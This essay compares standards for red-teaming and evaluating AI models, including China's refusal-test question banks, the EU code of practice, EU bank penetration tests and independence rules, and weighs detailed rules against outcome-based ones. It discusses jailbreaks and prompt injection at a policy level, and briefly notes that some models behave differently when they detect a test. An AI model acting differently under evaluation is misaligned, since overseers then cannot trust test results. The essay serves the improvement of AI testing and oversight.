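The questions that the model should answer are there to catch blanket refusals. Most of the numbers in this standard, the most detailed of the group, are advice. Only the 90% requirement appears in the main text. The sizes of the banks and samples, and the two limits on refusals, come from an appendix marked "for Reference". The main text requires a model to refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others, but sets no percentages for refusals.

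The procedure is a fixed test, not red-teaming, because nobody revises a question after the model refuses it. The standard tells companies to guard against injection and other malicious inputs, but it suggests checking this by reading the company's documents and logs rather than by attempting an attack. Red-teaming could still help a company write its questions, and the company could add newly discovered attacks in the monthly updates. The test would then show whether old failures had returned.

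These detailed rules don't make two companies' results comparable either, because each company writes its own questions and its own guide for recognising the 31 risks. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, so a company with a bank of 2,000 can choose the subjects of the other 870. A sample of 1,000 measures performance on that bank quite precisely, but a score of 95% on an easy bank may be a worse result than 91% on a hard one.

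A model can also pass while failing every question on one risk. Suppose the supplier of the bank's model followed this standard and included the minimum of 20 questions on misuse of personal information. A sample of 1,000 from a question bank of 2,000 would contain about ten of them. If the model answered all ten harmfully, its score would fall by only one percentage point. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, but it would require larger samples.

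The 10% limit on harmful answers applies to questions meant to provoke them, and to the model's output before any filtering. Users of the finished service should see far fewer harmful answers. The limit is most useful as a minimum standard for the underlying model.

Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud business helped draft the standard they are tested against. Their involvement probably made the requirements more practical, and perhaps easier to meet. CSET adds that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures while Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

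### The EU's code of practice

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to conduct and document adversarial testing. It doesn't specify how long the testing should last or who should do it, though the code of practice fills in some of the detail. The code covers the bank's supplier, if the supplier's model is advanced enough, but not the bank's assistant.

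Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A developer that hasn't signed must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, including by fining developers. It enforces the Act rather than the code, and the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Signatories can still expect the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, to judge their testing against the code.

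*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out its testing rules in an appendix to the safety chapter. Developers must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They write their own scenarios for how each risk could happen, in whatever number and detail is "appropriate".

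The code's main requirement on method is "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Elicitation means drawing out the full range of what a model can or will do, for example by giving it better tools or further training. The code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond best practice. This wording lets the requirement rise as attackers improve, without amendments, but it also leaves plenty of room for argument over whether a particular test was good enough.

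Two minimum requirements limit that leeway. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the developer's scenarios, and they must give the model the kinds of tools it will have in actual use. For example, a developer that expects its model to run inside coding agents can't test it only through a chat window.

Developers must also test their safeguards against attacks such as jailbreaking or attempts to train the safeguards away. The more a developer's case for release depends on a safeguard, the more thorough that testing must be. The code doesn't set a number of attempts, so it leaves open whether a safeguard that resists ten attempts but fails within 200 is good enough.

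On people, access and time, the appendix is more concrete:

- **Qualifications.** A tester might have a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, have designed a widely used or peer-reviewed test, or have worked for three years in a relevant field. The code calls these qualifications "indicative", so other evidence of expertise may do.
- **Access.** Testers should get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model if one exists, and may also need the model's internal calculations. This too is "as appropriate", and developers may weigh the security risks.
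- **Time.** Testers must have enough time to design or adapt their tests, correct faults, run the tests and analyse the results. "For example", the code says, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.

The 20 days are therefore a benchmark for judging whether testers had enough time, not a fixed minimum. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. A developer could defend a period that short by showing that the team had its tests ready or that other evaluators had longer. It would be harder to defend if the team needed to develop new tests, as Apollo Research did with the same model.

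The code normally requires developers to bring in independent outside evaluators as well as test the model themselves. Developers are exempt if the model is no more dangerous than an earlier model they can treat as safe, judged by its benchmark scores, its known features and the ways it could cause harm, or if they searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. One example of an adequate search is a public call for evaluators that stays open for 20 business days, separate from the 20 days for testing. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents a workshop the AI Office held on what should count as qualified and independent.

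The code has no pass mark. Each developer defines and justifies the level of risk it will accept, and reports to the AI Office on how its model compares with that level. Two developers could run equally good tests, get the same result and make opposite decisions about release while both following the code.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice could have been as precise about people who try to jailbreak a model as it is about attackers in computer security. One outside threat it describes is a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals, with several months, up to €1 million, and no existing access to the company. A similar description for jailbreaking would let the AI Office check whether a red team had the skill and resources of the attacker it was supposed to imitate.

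### How the EU tests banks

The EU's bank rules instead set out in detail who takes part and how the exercise runs, but leave the attack to the testers. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) follows an earlier framework, TIBER-EU, and draws repeatedly on experience with it. It binds banks that regulators class as systemically important and several other kinds of large financial firm, unless the authority in charge decides that a test isn't justified.

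| Role | Who they are | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Control team | A few trusted people, mostly the bank's own staff | Manage the test and keep it secret |
| Threat intelligence provider | Outside experts | Work out who might attack this bank and how, typically over about four weeks |
| Red team | Outside or internal testers | Attack the bank's live systems |
| Blue team | The bank's defenders | Respond as usual, without knowing that a test is under way |
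| Test managers | Staff of the public authority | Oversee the test and challenge the testers' proposals |

The active attack should last at least 12 weeks, and longer if the scope requires it. An outside red team needs a manager with at least five years' experience of penetration testing and red-teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in five earlier assignments. They must also supply five references and carry insurance against negligence and misconduct. In exceptional circumstances, a bank that can't find such people may hire others if it records how it reduces the added risk.

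The regulation describes the usual stages of an attack, from gathering information about the bank to reaching the targeted data, but requires them only "as appropriate". Testers work towards "flags", which are agreed objectives in the systems that support the bank's most important functions. Because the rules don't list permitted techniques, a team could use a prompt injection against a bank's AI assistant if that helped it reach a flag, but it could also leave the assistant untested.

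Testers who get stuck can receive a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, if the authority agrees. Otherwise they could spend the whole 12 weeks on one strong barrier and never test anything behind it. OpenAI gave UK AISI's testers similar help by letting them switch off individual protections.

Afterwards the attackers and defenders exchange reports, replay the attack together and try alternatives. The bank prepares a repair plan, and the authority can attest that the test met the rules. This attestation doesn't mean the bank kept the attackers out. Because there is no pass mark, a bank has less reason to steer testers towards its strongest systems. The authority's presence also makes it harder for managers to stop an embarrassing test, as happened to one of the contractors Ren and colleagues interviewed.

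AI developers couldn't adopt these rules unchanged. Twelve weeks is three times the code of practice's 20 business days, and some models have a successor within months. Experienced testers are also scarce. More than half of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had done the work for less than a year, and the code of practice accepts equivalent experience from neighbouring fields when a field is new. Keeping a test secret is also harder, since a model may recognise that it is being tested. But fixed roles, a minimum period and an official observer don't depend on the technology.

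### Rules about evaluators' independence

AEF-1 focuses on the conditions under which outside evaluators work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of such evaluators, published it in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* describes it as "a standard and checklist" for independent third-party evaluations. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so here too the people the standard covers helped write it.

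In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they are testing, but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them. He also objects that the forum's donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, an evaluator receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is evaluating, which his sister runs and his father has invested in.

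More detailed rules could close several of these gaps, for instance by requiring disclosure of consulting over the past three years. They would do less about another of his objections, that evaluators may soften their conclusions to be invited back. That pressure remains as long as the company chooses its evaluators, even if the evaluators disclose everything.

The EU's code of practice defines independence broadly instead of using a checklist. An independent evaluator has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and is free from its control. That could cover a pending job offer, but somebody has to decide whether it does. A checklist is easier to apply consistently, but an evaluator can satisfy every item and still have a conflict of interest that isn't on the list.

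The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which over 100 people signed. It asks every leading AI company to let in several outside organisations that have no other significant business with the companies, take no payment that depends on their findings, and keep "full editorial control". The letter isn't binding, and much depends on how companies interpret that phrase, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed.

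### Guidance on how to test

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are working on a specification for AI red-teaming called TS 42119-7. They registered the project on 15 April 2025, and the German standards body DIN still lists it as an approved work item, an early stage before any standard is published. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, the specification will offer guidance on choosing objectives, planning and carrying out exercises, and reporting findings, and is meant to suit every type of AI system and technology. Because it has to work for both chatbots and self-driving cars, it is unlikely to set an attempt budget or a pass mark.

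A companion specification, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, could be stricter because it covers only text-to-text systems. It is meant to contain requirements as well as guidance, and its methods include red-teaming. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore put the proposal forward for an April 2026 meeting of over 250 experts. A working group has prepared a draft, which builds on the red-teaming specification, so delays to that specification could hold up this one.

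Organisations that want something to follow now can use OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October. It divides the work into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The bank's testers would list every way into the assistant, including the chat window, uploaded documents and the account look-up, before deciding where to attack. They would also check whether an attacker who got in once could keep that access. The phases give inexperienced teams a useful order of work. If a company says it followed the manual, a buyer learns something about its process but still needs to ask what was tested, who tested it and how many attempts they made.

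Governments' own testing institutes have been slower to agree on red-teaming. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which now includes nine countries and the EU, finished its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, UK AISI announced. The guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, covers tests that a program grades, mostly tests of ability. It expressly leaves out red-teaming, even automated checks of whether a model refuses harmful requests, for which China's standard has percentages. It also leaves out most of the special problems of testing agents, though it says the network may address these areas later.

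Its distinction between scoring answers and prompting for them would still be useful for red-teaming. Evaluators who compare models should always score the answers with the same criteria and graders, but whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on the purpose. Identical prompts are right for testing whether a particular prompt works better on one model than another, but finding out the most that each model can do may require different prompts. Two red teams could likewise agree on what counts as a promise and still choose their own ways of getting one, provided they had the same amount of time and number of attempts.

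### The unpublished US framework

Outsiders can't judge how specific the US government's testing framework is. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for tests of whether the most advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, and the White House finished the framework by its August deadline (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). Companies can decline to take part. The order asks them to give the government a preview of powerful new models before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

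Days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, a White House official said the US had finalized voluntary AI safety tests. The official gave no immediate details of how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results, according to Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House still hadn't released the framework by 10 September.

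From what officials have disclosed, the tests are capability evaluations. They would become red-teaming if testers also tried to bypass the safeguards that stop ordinary users from hacking with a model.

The hacking challenges themselves are worth keeping secret because a developer could train its model on them and attackers might learn from them, but these reasons don't apply to the rules for testing. China publishes its sample sizes and pass marks without publishing any company's questions, and the EU publishes its rules for bank tests while keeping each test secret. The White House could similarly publish who does the testing, how long the testers get, which version of a model they receive and what happens if the results are alarming.

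## The case for and against detailed testing standards

Even if the White House publishes its framework, people will disagree about how detailed it should be. Some want a standard to specify the whole test so that every developer faces the same one, while others want it to state only what a developer must achieve. Much of the disagreement is about how developers and testers behave under each kind of rule, and China's AI tests and older security tests provide some evidence about this.

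### The case for detail

The argument for a detailed standard goes like this:

1. Vague duties permit weak tests.
2. Nobody can compare the results of different tests.
3. Buyers and regulators need to compare results.
4. So a standard should fix the test.

Vague terms have permitted weak tests in computer security. In a penetration test, someone tries to break in, whereas a vulnerability assessment may only list likely weaknesses. Lancaster University's *Ethical hacking industry needs greater professional standards* describes testers' frustration at competitors who offered vulnerability assessments "badged as penetration tests". A customer whose contract asked only for "a penetration test" might never notice the difference. Fazelpour and colleagues worry that ill-defined red-teaming similarly gives AI companies "a superficial way to self-certify their products".

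Defenders of loose wording can answer that the problem is weak supervision. If the bank's regulator had enough experts, it could reject a test done by two interns in an afternoon, even under a rule that said only "test adequately". But few regulators have many such experts, and the bank would find out only afterwards that it had done too little. With a minimum testing time, it would know in advance how long it had to test. This is a good argument for minimums, though it doesn't show that a standard should script the whole test.

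Results from different tests can still be compared when they are far apart. A bank can prefer an assistant that held out against experts for a month to one that promised a refund at the first attempt, even if the tests weren't identical. Smaller differences require similar tests, and using the same questions may not be enough. When institutes in Singapore and the US gave one model the same mathematics problems, the scores came close only after the institutes corrected differences in their code and settings. Detail made the scores comparable, but it had to cover settings that many standard-writers would overlook. In red-teaming it would also have to cover the testers' skill, which is much harder to specify.

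Buyers and regulators need comparisons only for some decisions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the French evaluation institute advises evaluators to first ask who will use the results and which results would change the next step. A bank that has already chosen its supplier needs a list of faults to fix, and knowing that a rival model did worse won't help. But a bank choosing between two suppliers needs a comparison, and so does a regulator that supervises 50 banks and has time to inspect five.

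Even for those decisions, the argument's conclusion goes too far. To compare two models, the bank needs testers to use the same goals, number of attempts and definition of a promise, but not the same attacks. Suppose threats break model A but flattery doesn't, and the reverse is true of model B. A standard that scripted only flattering requests would make A look safer, while testers who could choose their own attacks would soon break both.

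### The case against detail

Opponents of detailed standards argue as follows:

1. Attackers adapt to the defences they meet.
2. Fixed methods soon go out of date.
3. Developers can train for a published test.
4. A pass mark becomes the goal.
5. So a standard should state outcomes only.

The evidence that attackers adapt is strong, since adaptive attacks broke most of the published defences that Nasr and colleagues retested. A supporter of fixed tests could reply that most of the bank's customers won't study its safeguards, and that a fixed list catches common failures and checks that old ones haven't returned, with little effort. That is a reason to include a fixed list in the testing, but not to treat a good score on it as evidence that the assistant can resist a determined attacker.

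Attack methods also become outdated quickly. A human crowd beat an automated search in 2025, but by 2026 GPT-Red had overtaken human attackers. A standard that had required human testers in 2025 would already need revising. China's monthly updates deal with this problem, but they make companies' results even harder to compare. Other parts of a test, such as the definition of success, become outdated much more slowly. Before chatbots existed, lawyers could already have judged whether a reasonable customer would read a reply as a promise. The rapid change in attack methods is therefore a reason for a standard to leave the choice of attacks open, but not the definition of success.

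### How Chinese developers prepare

The best evidence on whether developers train for official tests comes from China. People who spoke to the Wall Street Journal said that specialised agencies now help companies pass the question test, much as tutors prepare students for the SAT (9to5Mac, *Apple Intelligence will be tested with 2,000 questions it must not answer*, 2025). In the standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China suggest that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to optimise the model and then test the model again. That passage doesn't tell companies to keep these questions separate from the ones they use to measure the pass rate, so a company could train its model on the same questions that decide whether it passes.

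The companies also run these tests themselves. *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, Bit Wise's explainer on the May 2024 draft, reports that companies could hire an outside agency to do the testing but essentially none did. An anonymous technology worker suggested that companies might use training data that broke the rules and hide it from regulators.

The evidence doesn't show that a test is worthless once a model has trained on its questions. A student who prepares for the SAT may learn some mathematics, and a model trained on thousands of varied questions may also behave as the authorities want on new ones. Finding out would require comparing the model's score on the questions it trained on with its score on new questions of the same kind. A large gap would show that the company had prepared for the test without changing how the model generally behaves.

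The authorities also test the models themselves. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* describes the registration process as it worked in 2024, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers. Companies gave the internet regulator test accounts before release, and officials or their contractors ran tests whose content they didn't publish. If the regulator wasn't satisfied, the company adjusted its model and tried again, sometimes for several rounds, and one lawyer said it wasn't really possible to fail.

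Unpublished questions are harder to train for. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* recommends keeping questions or answers private in automated tests for this reason. But the company learns a little more about what officials are looking for with each round, so secrecy becomes less effective. Secrecy also leaves companies unsure what they must achieve, and Bit Wise's sources complained that the procedures were poorly formalised and kept changing. Officials could reduce both problems by publishing the rules and using new questions in each round.

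Two accounts from China suggest that a published minimum need not become the target when a regulator can demand more and block a product until the developer complies. NetEase, which sells compliance help and so has an interest in making the test sound hard, said that provincial regulators often demanded higher scores than the draft required. It advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and to have their models refuse at least 97%, rather than 95%, of the questions they were supposed to refuse. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that gives even larger figures of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions.

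### Passing without being secure

Payment-card security shows what can happen when certifiers are less demanding. Businesses that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, a detailed set of security requirements. *Security Experts* (Vaas, 2007) reported that some merchants wanted to get certified as cheaply and easily as possible. Jeremiah Grossman, the founder of a security company, told Vaas that "the entire system seems to be set up not to find vulnerabilities".

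Grossman's business would benefit from stricter testing, but later research supported him. For *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) built an online shop with deliberate flaws and used it to test six scanning services that help merchants get certified. None fully followed the industry's scanning guidelines, and scanners certified shops that still had major flaws.

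This is weaker evidence against detailed standards than it looks, because the guidelines were detailed and the scanners failed to follow them. A merchant who wants a cheap certificate has a reason to choose a lenient scanner, and would have the same reason if the standard required only "adequate" security. The experiment better supports testing the testers, as the researchers did with their flawed shop.

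Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clearer case of gaming a detailed test. Their software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while it was running. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites the scandal as a stark example of companies exploiting specific rules. An AI model might pass a test similarly without its developer intending it, since some models already behave differently when they detect a test.

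A company can also game a pass mark by repeating the test and reporting only the best result. Suppose the bank's assistant passes if it makes at most 20 promises in 2,000 questions, and that it makes a promise 1.2% of the time whatever the question. It will make 24 promises on average, but it has about a one-in-four chance of making 20 or fewer. If the bank runs the test five times and reports only the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 75%. Requiring the bank to report every run would prevent this, so in this case the standard needs more detail.

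These arguments don't justify standards that state only outcomes, because someone still has to check whether the developer has achieved them. Schuett and colleagues give car crash tests as an example of regulation by broad objectives, but an engineer still has to choose a speed and crash the car. If a standard required only that the bank's assistant be "safe against manipulation", the bank would have to choose a test to prove it, and could choose an easy one. The regulator would then have the same weak tests that made people want detailed standards.

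### Rules, principles and red-teaming

Schuett and colleagues offer a way to decide how specific each requirement should be. They distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 70 miles per hour, from principles, such as "drive at a reasonable speed". Rules are easier to check and give companies more certainty. Principles can cover situations that nobody foresaw, and they leave the details to companies, which often know more than the regulator. Most regulation falls somewhere between the two, and one law can be specific about some duties and general about others.

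They propose four questions for deciding how specific a requirement should be:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear what behaviour would reduce it?
- How much do companies need legal certainty?
- Do companies' interests match the public's?

A 2024 paper concluded that requirements for red-teaming should stay "rather abstract for now", even in voluntary standards. Its reasons were that the methods were new and changing quickly, there were no established best practices, and developers knew best how to get the most out of their own models. Under this approach, a law might require companies to test for certain dangerous abilities, involve independent outsiders and use the results when deciding whether to release a model, but it would not prescribe the tests. Regulators would watch closely how companies followed these principles, and might even station staff permanently in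 the companies' offices.

Schuett and colleagues wanted reporting requirements to be "quite specific" because governments already had a fairly clear idea of what to ask for and companies had reasons to withhold information. They therefore recommended loose rules for how companies test and strict rules for what they disclose.

They list the assumptions behind their advice and say that a reader who rejects some of them might prefer more rules. Methods are still changing quickly, as they assume. Relying on developers' superior knowledge looks less justified for attacks on safeguards, because outsiders such as UK AISI and Gray Swan's contestants have proved good at them. These outsiders could help write minimum requirements for testers, testing time and scoring.

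Another assumption is that developers can cope with legal uncertainty, because only a handful of rich companies build the most advanced models. That may be true of the bank's supplier, but a small lender with its own assistant might not know what "adequate" testing means. Schuett and colleagues limit their proposal to the most advanced systems and want a lighter approach for the rest. But a small lender could well find a short list of exact requirements less of a burden than a broad principle that it must pay a lawyer to interpret.

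Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that companies' conflicting interests don't clearly favour either rules or principles. A company that puts profit before safety may interpret a principle in its own favour, but it may also follow a rule to the letter and exploit the gaps. They expect AI regulation to become more specific as best practices emerge. US nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. They note that the comparison has limits because nuclear regulators, unlike AI regulators, began with more expertise than the industry.

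### Industry objections to the EU code

Developers made similar arguments while the EU was drafting its code of practice. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, an unsigned position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls many of the draft's measures "overly prescriptive" and asks for measures based on outcomes.

One proposal the paper criticizes would have developers commit a specific percentage of their engineering hours. Using red-teaming as its example, the paper argues that this would lock in current approaches instead of encouraging better techniques and automation. The objection is strong because an automated attacker can make more attempts overnight than a person could in weeks, so a developer that automated its testing might appear to be doing less. Hours worked are also a poor measure of whether anyone found the important failures.

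The objection about outside evaluators is less convincing. The draft expected developers to give them enough time, engineering support, computing budgets and "non-restrictive" access on request. The paper says this goes far beyond current norms, in which developers give selected assessors access under strict security and confidentiality rules. It suggests that the code recognise outside research, responsible disclosure and bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) after release.

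The security concern is reasonable, though Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of the risk. Bug bounties are useful, but they begin after a product's public release, so they can't inform the decision to release it. Appealing to current norms doesn't help much either, because under them Apollo Research had too little time for a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

The final code addresses some of these concerns by leaving room for judgement about both access and time.

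The paper accepts detail in some areas. For protecting stored models, it suggests that the code defer to existing technical standards, and it names several. Security specialists have had decades to work out how to protect files, so a detailed standard is less likely to require a bad method. This fits Schuett and colleagues' view that rules work best when people already know what reduces the risk.

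### Should reports follow a template?

Detailed standards have more support for reporting than for any other part of a test. Penetration testing went through the same debate years ago. *The simulated security assessment ecosystem* (Knowles, Baron and McGarr, 2016) concluded that the industry might need standards, but not for the practical testing that most people had in mind. It found that the market was failing at the beginning of engagements, when the client agrees what the testers will attack, and at the end, when the client has to make sense of their report. The paper says this had left clients with "ambiguous and inconsistent services".

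The Bank of England's *STAR-FS Penetration Test Report Specification* (2024) already sets out a structure for reports on simulated attacks against financial firms and includes a form for testers to fill in. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want every AI audit report to cover its scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and to state how much confidence readers should have in it.

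The EU position paper objects to detailed documentation. It says that some of the information could reveal trade secrets, that readers might misinterpret figures that companies have no standard way of calculating, and that reports every six months would take safety staff away from more useful work.

The trade-secret objection mostly concerns how a company built its model. A report that testers made 100 attempts at each goal and achieved four of the 40 goals would reveal very little about that. The risk of misinterpretation is a reason to have a template. If one company counts every message as an attempt and another counts only attacks sent to the judge, readers will misunderstand the results unless the template defines an attempt.

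The objection to six-monthly reports is stronger. The bank's supplier might update its model twice in a month and then not at all for a year, so a fixed schedule is a poor guide to when the bank should test again. The position paper proposes that developers report when a model's risk changes in a major way. Brundage and colleagues go further and want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. The bank would then mark its old results as out of date on the day the supplier changed the model.

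Some findings are too dangerous to publish in full. UK AISI reports that the Canadian AI safety institute argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and method, combined with "selective disclosure", in which evaluators would withhold sensitive details such as insights into jailbreaks. A template makes such gaps easier to notice, because readers can see which boxes are marked "withheld".

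None of these replies solves one problem with templates, which is that people tend to look for things that fit the boxes. Nobody would have designed a box for a model that imitates its user's voice, as GPT-4o did, so a form should include space for findings that don't fit anywhere else. A form also can't make a poor test good, and filling it in neatly may give one more credibility than it deserves.

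### Fixing some parts and leaving others open

These arguments suggest that a standard should be strict about some parts of a test but let testers choose the attacks. Brundage and colleagues recommend something similar for audits, with a standard process in which auditors choose their own methods and can change the scope if they find something unexpected. They also want to protect the criteria against gaming, and worry that audits could otherwise become a "checkbox exercise". The EU's bank tests already work much like this.

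The international network's guidance makes a similar distinction, recommending that scoring always be the same but allowing prompting to vary. The guidance doesn't cover red-teaming, but its reasoning mostly applies there too. The bank can learn little about what a good attacker could achieve from an attack that doesn't suit its assistant.

Because attack success rates rise with the number of attempts, a red-teaming standard that doesn't specify which attacks to use must still set the number of attempts or require results for several different numbers of attempts.

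A company will look hard for the prompts that produce the best score when it wants to show how capable its model is, but it has a reason to attack the model weakly when it wants to show how safe it is. Leaving testers free to choose their attacks works only if they want to succeed, as Gray Swan's contestants did because they could win money. The bank could pay its testers a bonus for each different type of failure they find, which would also discourage them from repeating one easy attack.

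A standard with common scoring rules should also require people to check a sample of the judge's verdicts for each model. The network recommends human checks for all automated scoring and warns that automation can push evaluators towards measuring what a machine can easily score. For the bank, that might mean counting only the most explicit promises.

The biggest difference is that red teams sometimes find harms nobody thought of when writing the standard, so common scoring can't apply to them. The bank should therefore report what its open-ended search finds without turning it into a rate. How tightly to direct the testers would still depend on the purpose. STAR's specific instructions helped DeepMind compare how a model treated different groups, but they didn't make the conversations more varied overall.

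### One clause in three versions

Suppose a regulator has to write a clause about refund promises for every bank that launches an assistant. It could choose one of these:

| Version | Text of the clause |
|---|---|
| Loose | The bank shall test the assistant adequately before launch. |
| Question list | The bank shall put the 2,000 questions in the annex to the assistant, once each. The assistant passes if it makes at most 20 promises. |
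| Free attack | Testers shall play a customer with the chat window, document upload and one evening. For each of 40 fee disputes in the annex, a tester may make up to 100 attempts, using any attack. An attempt succeeds if two lawyers, working separately, agree that a reasonable customer would read the reply as a promise. The bank shall report the version tested, the testers' experience, every run, and how many disputes led to a promise within 1, 10 and 100 attempts. |

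The table shows how each version would probably work in four situations.

| | Loose | Question list | Free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A careless bank | Spends an afternoon on the test and reports no problems | Finds the common failures | Has to do a substantial amount of testing, but may choose poor testers |
| A bank that games the test | Chooses an easy test | Trains the assistant on the 2,000 questions | Chooses testers who won't try hard |
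| An honest bank with a novel product | Can test whatever matters | Passes a test that may miss the main risks | Has to change the threat model |
| A regulator comparing two reports | Cannot compare them | Can compare the scores, but they may mean little | Can compare large differences if the testers were equally good |

The question list works best for the careless bank. It is cheap, a program can send the questions, and the bank can't easily avoid it. If the assistant promises refunds to one customer in 20, the bank will almost certainly find out. The free-attack clause requires 40 evenings of testing, which a careless bank might give to its newest call-centre staff.

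A bank that wants to game the test will also prefer the question list. The annex is public, so the bank can train its assistant to handle those questions while leaving it just as willing to promise refunds when they are worded differently. Keeping the questions secret would help only until the bank had taken the test a few times. Under the free-attack clause, the bank can't prepare for attacks that the testers haven't invented yet. It could still train the assistant on the 40 published disputes, so the regulator should draw new ones from recent complaints for each test.

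Now suppose an honest bank builds an assistant that telephones customers who have missed a payment. Its main worry is that someone else will answer and learn about the customer's debts. The loose clause lets the bank concentrate on that risk. The question list makes it spend money testing typed questions about refunds, and a pass might persuade its managers that the product is safe. The free-attack clause assumes an attacker using a chat window, which this product doesn't have. The regulator could let the bank replace the threat model if the bank explained why and kept the rules on attempts, scoring and reporting. The results wouldn't be comparable with other banks', but no other bank has a product like this one.

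The free-attack clause is most useful to a regulator comparing two reports, but less useful than the exact numbers make it seem. If testers obtained a promise in four of the 40 disputes at one bank and eight of the 40 at another, the difference could easily be luck. A difference between four and 20 would be much too large to be luck, but the second bank might have hired better testers.

The clause needs one more requirement to deal with this. Before the real test, the regulator could give each team a copy of an assistant with ten planted faults and require the bank to report how many the team found. Suppose each bank's testers obtained promises in four of the 40 disputes, but the first bank's team had found nine of the planted faults and the second bank's only three. The regulator should trust the first bank's result more and send the second bank better testers. Planting faults would also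 expose a bank that had deliberately chosen weak testers, as long as the team didn't know which faults to look for and couldn't tell the practice assistant from the real one.
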